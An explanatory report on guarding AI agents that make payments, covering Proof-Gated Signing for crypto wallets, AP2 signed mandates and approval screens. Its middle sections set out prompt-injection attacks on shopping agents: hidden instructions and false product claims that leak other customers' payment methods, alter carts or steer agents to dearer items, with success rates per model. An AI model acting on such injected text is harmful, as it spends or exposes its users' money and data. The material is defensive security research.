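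This works because the owner's account is a smart-contract wallet, which is controlled by a program on the blockchain. The program can test conditions before and after a transaction and cancel the transaction if any condition fails. It might limit how much of a token can leave the account in each period, or require that a balance rise by a set amount. The blockchain's computers enforce these rules, so the rules hold even if an attacker controls the agent's server.

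However, an owner who grants authority without such rules gives away control of the entire account. MetaMask also warns that the rules don't guarantee the account's final state, and tells developers to consider the combined effect of the rules.

### Simulation and state drift

Lists and caps work well for payments, where the transaction contains the recipient and the amount. A swap is harder to check because the transaction contains the address of a pool and an amount to sell, but what the wallet receives depends on the pool's code and current balances. Many wallets therefore simulate a transaction before signing it. They run it on a copy of the blockchain's current state and show the owner what would leave and enter the wallet.

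The transaction itself runs later, when the state may be different. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls this difference state drift and describes several ways for an attacker to cause it:

- In a sandwich attack, the attacker finds the company's pending swap, which is usually public, and buys the same token first to raise its price. The company then buys at the higher price, and the attacker sells.
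- The administrator of an upgradeable contract replaces its code after the check.
- The owner of a token that charges a fee on transfers raises the fee after the check.

Thieves have already used this gap. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that one cryptocurrency user lost 143.45 ether, about $460,895. SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* says attackers lured victims to a fake website with a button for claiming funds. The simulation showed a small gain, but the attackers changed the state of the contract behind the button before the signed transaction ran, and the transaction emptied the wallet. Neither account mentions an AI agent, but a guard that relied on simulation would have had the same misleading evidence as the victim.

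The remedy is a post-condition, a condition that the wallet checks after the transaction has run. If the check fails, the whole transaction is cancelled. MetaMask offers a post-condition called "Added protection". MetaMask's ordinary simulations may not match what happens on the blockchain, but with this option a mismatch cancels the transaction and the user loses only the network fee.

Someone still has to decide how far the actual result may differ from the simulated one. Prices in a pool change constantly, so a wallet that required an exact match would cancel many legitimate swaps. A loose condition would allow an attacker to take money.

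### Proof-Gated Signing

Ghosh's system derives the post-conditions from a policy for the whole wallet. For each transaction:

1. The guard simulates the transaction and records its effects on the wallet.
2. It refuses if the effects break one of four fixed rules. Money sent to accounts that a private key controls must go to approved payees, within a cap for each. No untrusted address may keep permission to withdraw tokens. Contracts that the wallet owns must keep their owner. Tokens without a known price may not enter or leave.
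3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once, checks that the simulated loss is acceptable at every price within a given band.
4. The guard sets a minimum for each balance change, and the solver checks that every outcome at or above these minimums is acceptable too.
5. The guard signs the transaction together with the minimums, and the wallet's contract enforces them.

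A loss is acceptable if

$$L \le sV + f$$

where $L$ is the value the wallet loses apart from approved payments, $V$ is the value it sends out apart from approved payments, $s$ is the largest share of $V$ that it may lose, and $f$ is a fixed allowance so that small transactions can cover their costs. Ghosh defines the first two as

$$L = -\sum_a \Delta_a p_a - \sum_a \pi_a p_a$$

$$V = \sum_a \left(\max(-\Delta_a, 0) - \pi_a\right) p_a$$

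For each asset $a$, $\Delta_a$ is the change in the wallet's balance, $p_a$ is the price, and $\pi_a$ is the amount the guard credits as an approved payment. If the agent pays Northwind 4,800 tokens at the registered account, the balance falls by 4,800 and the credit is 4,800, so $L$ and $V$ are both zero.

A session budget limits the total. If $W_{\text{spent}}$ is the loss so far in the session and $W_{\max}$ the budget, the guard also requires

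$$W_{\text{spent}} + L \le W_{\max}$$

### One swap

Suppose the company's agent wants to pay 10,000 USDC for WETH, a token version of ether. The pool quotes 3.98 WETH, and the reference prices are $1 for USDC and $2,500 for WETH. We use the settings from Ghosh's tests: $s$ is 3 per cent, $f$ is $25, each true price may differ from its reference by up to 0.5 per cent, and the wallet may receive up to 1 per cent less than the simulation predicted.

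At the reference prices, the company sends $10,000 and receives $9,950, a loss of $50. The guard has to allow for worse. The tolerance of 1 per cent makes the guaranteed minimum 3.9402 WETH. The worst prices in the band are $1.005 for USDC, which makes what the company gives away more valuable, and $2,487.50 for WETH, which makes what it receives less valuable. The loss is then

$$L = 10{,}000 \times 1.005 - 3.9402 \times 2{,}487.50 \approx 249$$

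and the allowance is

$$sV + f = 0.03 \times 10{,}050 + 25 = 326.50$$

The loss is within the allowance, so the guard signs if the session budget also covers it. If the pool would return only 3.90 WETH when the swap runs, the wallet cancels the swap and the company keeps its 10,000 USDC.

The same calculation for two other quotes shows when the guard tightens its terms or refuses:

| Quoted WETH | Minimum WETH | Loss at the worst prices | Allowed loss | Decision |
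|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.98 | 3.9402 | $249 | $326.50 | Sign |
| 3.92 | 3.92 | $299 | $326.50 | Sign, with no tolerance |
| 0.04 | None set | $9,950.50 | $326.50 | Refuse |

For the quote of 3.92 WETH, the usual tolerance would permit a loss of about $397, which is too much. The guard therefore tries again without the tolerance and signs only with the minimum set to the full 3.92 WETH. The pool that pays 0.04 WETH fails the check on the simulated result, so the guard never sets a minimum for it.

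### Why the check survives drift

The guard can't predict what others will do before the swap runs, so Ghosh's theorem concerns every possible outcome that meets the minimums. Let $c$ be the list of minimum balance changes. The solver establishes that

$$\forall p \in [\underline{p}, \overline{p}]\;\; \forall \Delta \ge c:\quad L(\Delta, p) \le s\,V(c, p) + f \;\wedge\; W_{\text{spent}} + L(\Delta, p) \le W_{\max}$$

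In words, for every set of prices in the band and every outcome at least as good as the minimums, the loss stays within both limits. The wallet's contract records the balances, runs the swap and compares the new balances with $c$ in one blockchain transaction, so nobody can change the state between the swap and the comparison. If the transaction completes, the solver has already covered its outcome, even if the attacker changed the state after the solver's check but before the transaction.

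The solver searches for a counterexample, meaning prices and an outcome that would break the policy. If it finds one, the guard can report it to the agent as the reason for refusing. Ghosh concedes that this policy doesn't need a solver, because the worst case is always at the edge of the permitted ranges, which ordinary code could check as we did above. The solver would be more useful for complicated policies, such as ones where the prices of several assets move together.

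The minimums resemble the minimum output a trader can set on an ordinary swap. But the agent sets the swap's minimum itself, and a misled agent may set it to zero. A minimum output also covers only one asset, so it wouldn't catch a small extra transfer to the attacker hidden in the same batch.

### How the guards compared

Ghosh tested the system on a simulated blockchain with 260 scripted scenarios, ten in each of 26 families. Fourteen families were attacks, including an invoice paid to the attacker, a false exchange pool and five kinds of drift. The other twelve were legitimate payments, swaps and deposits. An attack counted as successful if money reached the attacker or an address nobody could recover it from, or if the wallet lost ownership of its treasury contract. This measure doesn't depend on the guard's policy.

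| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios passed | Total loss to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, no post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Proof-Gated Signing prevented 131 of the 140 harmful scenarios and passed 117 of the 120 legitimate ones. In the 50 drift scenarios, the attacker gained nothing. The wallet cancelled 40 of those transactions. In the other ten, the attacker could read the post-conditions before the swap ran and tried to take as much as the conditions allowed, but the pool's fees made every attempt unprofitable. Whether such attempts are profitable depends on the size of the pool and the trades. In general, such an attacker could take up to about 1 per cent of what the company should receive, or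 about $100 in our example.

The allowlist failed against 40 attacks, all of them drift attacks through contracts or tokens on the list. It stopped every attempt to pay an unapproved account, so a payee list might be enough for an agent that only pays suppliers in stablecoins. Simulation without post-conditions missed all 50 drift attacks and nine slow drains.

The same nine drains were the only attacks that Proof-Gated Signing failed to prevent. The agent made a series of swaps through the attacker's pool, each losing about 1.8 per cent, which the policy allows as an ordinary trading cost. The $5,000 session budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. But the budget resets each session, so an attacker could empty a $200,000 wallet over 40 or more sessions.

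A smaller budget would slow this down but block more legitimate transactions, because ordinary fees count towards it. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each. The guard passed 183 of the 200, and the budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, in three sessions. When the pools' prices could drift from the guard's fixed reference prices, the guard passed only 155.

The guard typically added about 0.16 seconds of delay. The extra work on the blockchain would cost about a dollar at a moderate network fee, if ether is worth $2,500.

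Ghosh, the preprint's only author, designed both the guard and the attacks. Each attack family has ten scenarios, so the overall rates depend on which families Ghosh included. Two more kinds of slow drain would have lowered the prevention rate considerably. The tests used simplified pools, replayed no real thefts and did not measure how often real transactions drift. An outside audit found a flaw in an earlier draft, which credited the amount the agent meant to pay even if the token's transfer fee took part of it. In ten scenarios the attacker raised that fee after the check, so the approved payee received only 10 to 70 per cent of the money. The wallet's balance fell by exactly the expected amount, and only a new post-condition on the amount the payee received caught the theft.

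### A language model as reviewer

A company could instead ask a second language model whether the transaction makes sense. Ghosh tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model received the user's task and a readable version of the transaction, with labels for known addresses, and answered "allow" or "deny". In a second version of the test, it also received the simulation's results.

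The reviewer prevented 58.3 per cent of the attacks in both versions, against 93.3 per cent for Proof-Gated Signing on the same scenarios. The equal totals hide large differences. The table gives the number of attacks prevented out of five for the families on which the defences differed:

| Attack | Allowlist | Reviewer | Reviewer with simulation | Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid to the attacker | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
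| Payment to a look-alike address | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| False pool that pays 1% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pool whose code changes after the check | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised after the check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| False bridge to another blockchain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow drain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simulation exposed the false pool by showing that almost nothing would come back. But it misled the reviewer about the pool whose code the attacker replaced later. The reviewer approved all five transactions involving that pool when given the simulation, but only two without it. A plausible explanation is that the simulation ran before the replacement, so it accurately showed an honest pool, but the pool had changed by the time the transaction ran. This is only a handful of cases with one model.

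The reviewer was better at recognising risk. Without the simulation, it noticed the missing minimum output in all five sandwich scenarios and rejected the swaps before any attack. For the same reason, it also rejected legitimate swaps where the agent had been careless but no attacker was waiting. A company might therefore use a reviewer to stop questionable transactions and leave the payee list to ordinary software, which blocked all the forged-invoice payments that the reviewer missed.

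### Twenty episodes with live agents

In the scripted scenarios, the agent has already been fooled. Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model operated the wallet themselves, each doing ten tasks. Six of the tasks contained an injection.

Both models ignored a forged invoice and an advertisement for a fake pool. Neither paid a made-up fee in a tool's reply, though Haiku abandoned the whole task. Opus also declined a fake token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership of the treasury contract. Haiku reported that it had tried to act on both, but the software running the agent blocked it before any transaction reached the guard.

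The injection that worked on both models was some documentation that included a false bridge. A bridge moves tokens between blockchains, and a deposit into a false one looks the same as a deposit into a real one. The guard blocked the deposit because money would leave and nothing would come back. It would block a deposit into a real bridge for the same reason, so the owner has to approve real bridges in advance, as with payees.

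The models knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more or less careful than usual. One successful injection per model is little evidence of how often a guard would be needed, but the episodes show how an attack can get past a capable model without looking suspicious.

### Outside the proof

A theorem about the wallet's balances doesn't cover assets the guard isn't tracking, such as unique digital tokens or unusual investment positions. It also doesn't cover signatures that never become a transaction from the wallet. Some tokens accept a signed message called a permit, which lets another address withdraw them. The owner sends nothing to the blockchain when signing a permit, so there is no transaction for the guard to simulate. A company has to block permits separately, or the agent could sign one and let another address withdraw the tokens without the guard checking it.

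Some protections depend only on the simulation. For example, no post-condition enforces the rule against sending money to unapproved accounts when a contract passes on ether during the transaction. If a contract started doing this after the check, the guard could rely only on its limits on the wallet's total loss.

The proof also takes the owner's settings as given. If the company sets $s$ to 30 per cent by mistake, the solver will correctly prove that a swap losing 25 per cent is acceptable. If the guard uses the same faulty price feed as the agent, the sale of ether at $2,000 will look fair. An attacker who can't profit may still make transactions fail repeatedly, which costs the company network fees and may delay a payment.

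### A wrong payment to the right account

Even with correct settings and prices, the guard can't check whether the company owes the money. When the agent pays an approved supplier, the formula credits the full amount, so $L$ stays at zero. The payment uses none of the session budget, and only the supplier's own cap limits it.

Suppose Northwind's cap is $10,000 and a false exchange rate makes the agent send 9,600 tokens for the $4,800 invoice. The account is on the list, the amount is under the cap and the payee receives every token, so the guard signs. The agent might also pay a second copy of the invoice, or pay one supplier for another's work. These mistakes are easier to correct than a theft because the company knows who received the money and can ask for it back.

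A payee list does not stop fraud by an approved supplier. If a supplier such as Northwind invoices for paper it never delivered, or an attacker registers as a supplier and does some genuine work first, the account that benefits from the fraud will already be on the list. Several people can also share an approved address. On some blockchains, an exchange receives many customers' deposits at one address and uses a memo to identify each customer, so an attacker who changes the memo can redirect the money without changing the address.

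Ordinary software can prevent some of these payments by blocking a second payment for the same invoice number, or by requiring the memo to match the supplier's record. It can catch the payment of 9,600 tokens only if it has a record that the employee authorised just $4,800. That figure has to come directly from the employee, because an agent that has accepted a false exchange rate might also pass on a false amount.

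## Do signed payment mandates protect the choice they record?

A mandate can give the guard a reliable record of the employee's order. It is a signed statement in which a user or merchant authorises a purchase that an agent makes. One such scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2's signatures show who approved a purchase and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not why the agent proposed it.

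### One purchase through AP2

Suppose Northwind also sells paper through an online shop that supports AP2. The shop lists Standard paper at $40 a box and Premium at $50, with free delivery. An employee asks the agent to order 120 boxes of paper, which would cost $4,800 at the Standard price.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider that manages the user's payment methods, and a trusted surface, which is a screen that shows the user the purchase and prompts for consent. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model.

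AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the steps for a purchase when the user is present:

1. The agent assembles a cart with the shop, and the shop signs a record of the checkout.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts one mandate for the checkout and another for the payment.
4. The trusted surface shows both to the employee, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. It then signs them with the employee's key. Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout, so neither is valid for a different cart.
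5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Earlier versions of AP2 had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate, and researchers still use these names. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has only checkout and payment mandates, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed one approves a specific purchase.

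| Older name | Nearest equivalent in version 0.2 | Who signs | What the signature proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Open checkout and payment mandates | The user | The user authorised purchases that meet these conditions |
| Cart mandate | Closed checkout mandate, containing the shop's signed checkout | The shop signs the checkout. The user signs the mandate if present, and otherwise the agent does | The shop offered this cart, and the user or agent approved it |
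| Payment mandate | Closed payment mandate | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The user or agent approved this amount for this merchant and checkout |

In one variant, the company that provides the agent signs in place of the user. The signature then proves only that this company vouches for the user's approval.

An employee who won't be present for the purchase signs open mandates in advance. These can limit the merchants, the items, the payees and the amount, and they contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. The agent later signs the closed mandates, and the shop and the credential provider check them against the employee's conditions. If the open mandates named Northwind as the only payee and set a maximum of $4,800, the credential provider would refuse a payment of $9,600.

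However, the agent drafts these conditions. An agent that has read a forged invoice might list the attacker as an approved payee, and the employee would have to notice this on the trusted surface. Having ordinary software fill in the payee from the company's supplier register would be safer.

### Limits that a developer may leave empty

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". It tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. If an injection makes the agent choose a malicious product, the mandate's conditions are supposed to limit the damage.

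This works only if somebody sets the conditions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examined the two sample shopping agents in AP2's published code. The agent for users who are absent sets a list of payees and a range of amounts. The one for users who are present sets no conditions, and the code finds no violation when the list of conditions is empty.

An empty list doesn't break AP2's rules, because a user who is present approves the finished cart, and the specification attaches conditions to open mandates. But it leaves the user's attention as the only safeguard against paying for a manipulated choice.

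AP2's rule against using one open mandate for two purchases has a similar weakness. The agent must not try again until it has a signed rejection of its first attempt, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers and payment networks may reject a second attempt, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

### The first published attacks

As far as Louck and his co-authors know, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) were the first to publish injection attacks on AP2, in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six trials, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the instruction's influence is less certain.

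In a second attack, a malicious user typed prompts asking for other customers' data, and the agent disclosed some in two of ten trials. Louck and colleagues write that the study had no baseline without an attack, but a revised version of the study includes ten trials without one, in which the agent recommended nothing irrelevant. The study used only one shopping request and one model, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how common they would be.

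### Three attacks through product descriptions

Louck and colleagues assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant, who can write anything in its own product descriptions. They ran AP2's sample code unmodified, with 51 fictional customers, and tested three attacks:

| Attack | What the merchant's text does | What counted as success | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | The agent's request names another customer | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
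| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to alter the cart | The signed cart contains an item the shop never displayed, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a false claim in favour of a dearer product | The agent recommends that product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The Flash-Lite models are small and cheap, but AP2's sample agents use them by default. The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers reworded the attacks. In the first round, Vault Whisper succeeded 32 per cent of the time and Branded Whisper 14 per cent. The rates can't be used to rank the attacks by danger, because Selection Whisper was run on a newer model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it succeeded only 23.3 per cent of the time.

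Vault Whisper exposes short descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers. The attack works because the sample wallet accepts whatever email address the agent gives it and returns that person's payment methods. The lookup happens before there is a cart, so no mandate can restrict it. The agent is again a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but Louck and colleagues could still reproduce the attack when they wrote their paper.

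### A false claim instead of a command

In the Northwind purchase, a dishonest shop could write in the description of Premium paper that it has discontinued Standard and replaced it with Premium. To fill the order, the agent buys 120 boxes of Premium for $6,000, which is $1,200 more than necessary. The description contains no command, so training a model to reject commands doesn't directly address this attack.

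Louck and colleagues tested this third attack on 17 Google models, from small open ones to the Pro range, and on one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every Google model recommended the dearer product at least 23.3 per cent of the time. These are some of the results:

| Model | Recommended the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
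| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared to resist completely, but only because an output length limit cut off its replies before the product's name appeared. The test included no Gemini 4 model and used GPT-5.5 rather than the newer GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not apply to the newest models.

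Claude Opus 5 treated the claim as something to verify. It asked the merchant about availability, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. So a model can resist this attack, but a merchant or payment company usually can't choose which model a customer's agent runs on.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed, but it is consistent with Wang and Saxena's results for trading agents.

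Louck and colleagues also tried the claim on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant still recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when they pasted the claim into the chat, but it recommended the more expensive one in all 12 trials when it fetched the same text from a web page. A page without the claim never had this effect. The researchers attribute the difference to a filter on what users type, though the experiment shows only that the result depended on how the text reached the assistant. A shopping agent gets most of its product information by fetching web pages.

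### Why the signed cart looks normal

The manipulated cart lists Premium paper at $50 a box, the price the shop displayed. The total is correct, the money goes to Northwind, and the hash matches the shop's signed checkout. The only false statement is in the product description, and AP2 doesn't check whether descriptions are true.

Another employee might prefer Premium paper and order the same 120 boxes, producing a cart with the same contents. A check that reads only the cart's contents gives the same answer in both cases, so it either lets the manipulated purchase through or blocks the genuine one. To tell them apart, software needs information from outside the cart, such as the cheaper product the agent passed over or the most the employee wanted to spend.

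The signatures might even count against the company in a dispute, because AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence. If the employee approved the Premium cart because the agent told them that Standard was unavailable, the record would contain a valid approval of Premium but might not include the false claim.

### A-VIP

Louck and colleagues designed a defence called A-VIP, with a separate check for each attack.

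Against Vault Whisper, it removes customers' email addresses from the wallet request:

1. The agent sends the credential provider its session number, a hash of the cart and the merchant's identity.
2. The provider works out from the login who the customer is, and returns a token that reveals nothing about them.
3. The merchant presents the token together with its signed cart.
4. The provider accepts it only if nobody has used it before, it hasn't expired, the merchant is the one the token was issued for, and the cart matches the hash.

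The agent can't ask for another customer's payment methods because the request has no place for a customer's name. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler fix, in which the wallet refuses lookups for anyone but the logged-in customer, would also stop the leak. The token also prevents another merchant from reusing it or applying it to a different cart. But credential providers and payment processors have to change their software to support it.

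Against Branded Whisper, A-VIP compares the cart with what the shop displayed. When the shop shows its products, software saves each product's identifier, price and currency. Let $S$ be this saved list. For each line $i$ of the cart, let $a_i$ be the product, $p_i$ the unit price, $q_i$ the quantity and $Q_i$ the quantity the user asked for. If $T$ is the total, the cart must satisfy

$$(a_i, p_i) \in S, \qquad q_i \le Q_i, \qquad T = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

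The currency must match too, and the money must go to the merchant that displayed the product. Taxes, delivery charges and discounts can pass as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user authorised them. Further checks reject reused mandates, mandates that stay valid for too long, and a second cart signed under the same approval.

To counter Selection Whisper, A-VIP finds the cheapest product that meets the request. If the agent has chosen a more expensive one and the user gave no budget, A-VIP asks the user to confirm.

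### Checking the paper order

Here is how A-VIP would treat seven versions of the cart for 120 boxes, if the employee gave no budget:

| Cart | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 120 Standard at $40 | $4,800 | Accept |
| 120 Standard at $44 | $5,280 | Reject, because the displayed price was $40 |
| 130 Standard at $40 | $5,200 | Reject, because the employee asked for 120 |
| 120 Standard at $40, plus a $300 storage plan | $5,100 | Reject, because the shop never displayed the plan |
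| 120 Standard at $40, with a wrong total | $5,000 | Reject, because the lines add up to $4,800 |
| 120 Standard at $40, payable to another merchant | $4,800 | Reject, because Northwind displayed the paper |
| 120 Premium at $50 | $6,000 | Ask the employee about the extra $1,200 |

The first six decisions need only comparisons and arithmetic, so rewording the product description can't change them. The last one is harder to automate. A program can find the cheapest box of paper, but deciding which laptops or legal services meet the request may take judgement.

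### What a budget changes

If the employee adds a budget of $5,000 and the agent puts it in the mandate as a maximum, the credential provider refuses payment for the $6,000 cart without asking the employee.

If the budget is $7,000, the Premium cart is within the limit. A-VIP treats a stated budget as permission to spend up to that amount, so it doesn't ask for confirmation, and the company pays the extra $1,200. A budget therefore limits the loss from a false claim, but it can also remove the confirmation request that would have exposed the claim.

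Louck and colleagues say that a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection, but this seems true only of tight budgets. They also say that a generous budget would send such carts to the confirmation step. This conflicts with their description of the rule, and in their tests A-VIP asked no questions about legitimate purchases with a stated budget.

### How well the checks worked

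The researchers tested A-VIP with carts from their own attacks. The comparison with the displayed products and the checks on payees and mandates together caught all seven kinds of altered cart. As expected, they caught none of 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks. The spending rule flagged all 68 because each contained a product more expensive than the cheapest match.

The spending rule can also interrupt legitimate purchases. In 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 that stated no budget and in none of the eight that did. The company could expect a confirmation request whenever an employee wants better paper and doesn't state a budget. As with CaMeL, people may start approving everything, though that also depends on the design of the confirmation screen.

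A merchant can get past the rule entirely by ensuring that the product it wants to sell is the cheapest match, or by bundling an unwanted accessory into a single product so that the cart shows only one line.

Louck and colleagues report no false alarms from the cart comparison, but that is largely by design, since an honest cart should match what the shop displayed. Their tests didn't involve real shops, where prices change between browsing and checkout. If Northwind raised its price from $40 to $41 after the agent saw the listing, A-VIP would reject an honest cart, and the agent would have to fetch the listing again.

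The proof for the wallet token covers only a small model with three users, two sessions and three merchants. Software checked every possible state of that model, assuming that the signatures themselves were secure. The proof doesn't cover a dishonest credential provider or a criminal who takes over a customer's login.

A-VIP also includes a scanner that looks for suspicious text. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary carts but flagged 12 per cent of 50 deliberately difficult harmless texts. Attackers who could see its verdicts and try again used language models to reword commands, and got 79 per cent of Branded Whisper texts and 17 per cent of Vault Whisper texts past it. The scanner is therefore only a secondary layer, and the wallet token and cart comparison don't depend on it.

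AP2's own conditions were useful when the researchers filled them in. They took carts from 27 models that had accepted false claims about a transaction:

| False claim in the merchant's text | Carts | Which AP2 condition stopped them? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment should go to a different payee | 634 | The payee list stopped all |
| The final price is higher than displayed | 534 | A maximum at the displayed price stopped all |
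| An extra item comes with the product | 597 | The maximum stopped none, because the total didn't change |
| A dearer product replaces the cheaper one | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all |

The comparison didn't include AP2's condition on items, which lists the acceptable products and their quantities. As defined, it would reject a separate line for an extra item. It would also reject Premium paper if the employee had approved only Standard, but the employee would then have to choose the product before the agent starts shopping, which someone using an agent to choose among unfamiliar products can't do.

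Louck and colleagues released their tests as AP2-WhisperBench, which contains 1,544 scenarios, 1,050 of them harmless. Developers can run the scenarios before each release to see whether a new model or sample agent has become easier to fool. Since the scenarios are public, developers could also train models on them, and a good score would then be weak evidence that a model resists new attacks. The team designed both the attacks and the defence, A-VIP, so an independent test with unfamiliar attacks would be stronger evidence that A-VIP works.

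These results concern sample software, not thefts from customers. Mao and colleagues described AP2 in early 2026 as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. But developers often start from sample code, so an empty list of conditions in a sample can end up in a shop's software.

### Verifiable Intent and x402

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is a draft specification for a chain of signed credentials. The chain provides evidence that an agent acted within the scope a person delegated. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs a credential that links a customer's identity to a payment method, and the customer signs another that sets limits for the agent. Mastercard says the format should work across wallets, agent protocols and payment networks.

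Verifiable Intent may help prevent some bad purchases, although Louck and colleagues regard it only as a record for settling disputes afterwards. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, the agent presents its credential when it acts, and the credential limits merchants, items, payees and amounts. A payment company could therefore refuse a purchase outside those limits before any money moves. But according to the same draft, these limits don't connect the action to the state of the world at that moment. If Premium paper is within the limits, a valid credential doesn't show whether Standard paper is still in stock.

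x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, deals with a simpler problem. As Mao and colleagues describe it, an agent requests a web resource, such as a price feed, and the server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions in a form that software can read. The agent pays and repeats the request. This lets a server charge for each request without setting up an account for the customer, but a completed payment doesn't show that anyone wanted the data or that the price was fair.

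The server's instructions are also untrusted context, because whoever runs the server sets the price and names the recipient. A fake documentation site like the one Zscaler found could request payment this way, and x402 on its own wouldn't distinguish it from a real one. Developers can combine x402 with AP2, whose documentation includes a sample in which the agent buys something through x402 while the user is away. The user's mandate can then limit how much the agent pays and to whom.

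## When must a person approve, and what should they be shown?

A payment mandate protects the company only if the person who signs it understands what they are approving. The same is true whenever a guard holds a payment for the owner to approve or reject. A false payment can go through unseen if the guard requests approval too rarely, but people stop reading the requests if there are too many.

### Why the agent shouldn't write the confirmation

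The easiest confirmation to build is a message in the chat. After reading a forged invoice, the agent writes that it is ready to pay Northwind's December invoice of $4,800 and asks the employee to reply "yes". The supplier, month and amount are all correct, but the message may omit the account number or include it without any note that it is new.

The agent writes the approval request from a context that includes the attacker's text, so an injection that changes the recipient can also change how the agent describes the payment. It may even make the agent skip the request, which is why some of the memories planted in CrAIBench included claims that the user had already approved.

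Many products show the user even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes prompts that ask only whether to allow an action and leave users "essentially guessing". Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line.

As with AP2's trusted surface, ordinary software should build the approval screen. It should build it from the transaction that the guard is about to sign. The screen should appear in an app or on a device that the agent can't log in to, and the owner's answer should go straight to the guard. The agent's explanation can still be useful, because the transaction doesn't include the reason for it, but the screen should show the explanation separately and label it as the agent's.

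### Dynamic linking

Engineers call this principle "what you see is what you sign". European payment law has a version of it called dynamic linking, in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It applies when a customer confirms a remote electronic payment with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The bank or other payment provider must then:

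- make the payer aware of the amount and the payee;
- generate an authentication code specific to that amount and payee;
- accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to;
- ensure that "any change to the amount or the payee" invalidates the code.

The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. The European Banking Authority has explained that the rule doesn't prescribe a technical method. One possible method is to compute the code as

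$$c = F_k(\text{amount}, \text{payee}, n)$$

where $F$ is a cryptographic function, $k$ is a secret key and $n$ is a number used only once. If the owner approves $4,800 for one account and malicious software then substitutes another, the code no longer matches. But if the screen shows the attacker's account from the start and the owner approves it, the code is valid. The rule ensures that the bank pays the account the owner agreed to, not that the account belongs to the supplier.

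For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and to the list of payees. As worded, this requirement wouldn't catch software that moved $1,000 from one supplier on the list to another, because neither the total nor the list would change.

Article 5 keeps its original wording in the consolidated text of September 2023. The Commission proposed in 2023 to replace the payments directive behind it, so the rule may move into new legislation. Article 17 lets providers skip this authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that those systems are equally secure. A company whose agent pays through such a system might therefore not get a code for each payment.

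A company that pays in stablecoins with its own key has no bank to issue a code. Its signature covers the amount and the address, which gives part of the same protection, but the company lacks a readable screen.

### Clear signing

When the agent pays Northwind in USDC, the wallet receives the address of the token's contract, a four-byte code for the function to call, and the recipient and amount as long numbers. The amount, 4,800 USDC, appears as 4,800,000,000 because the contract counts in millionths of a USDC. Approving data like this without being able to read it is called blind signing.

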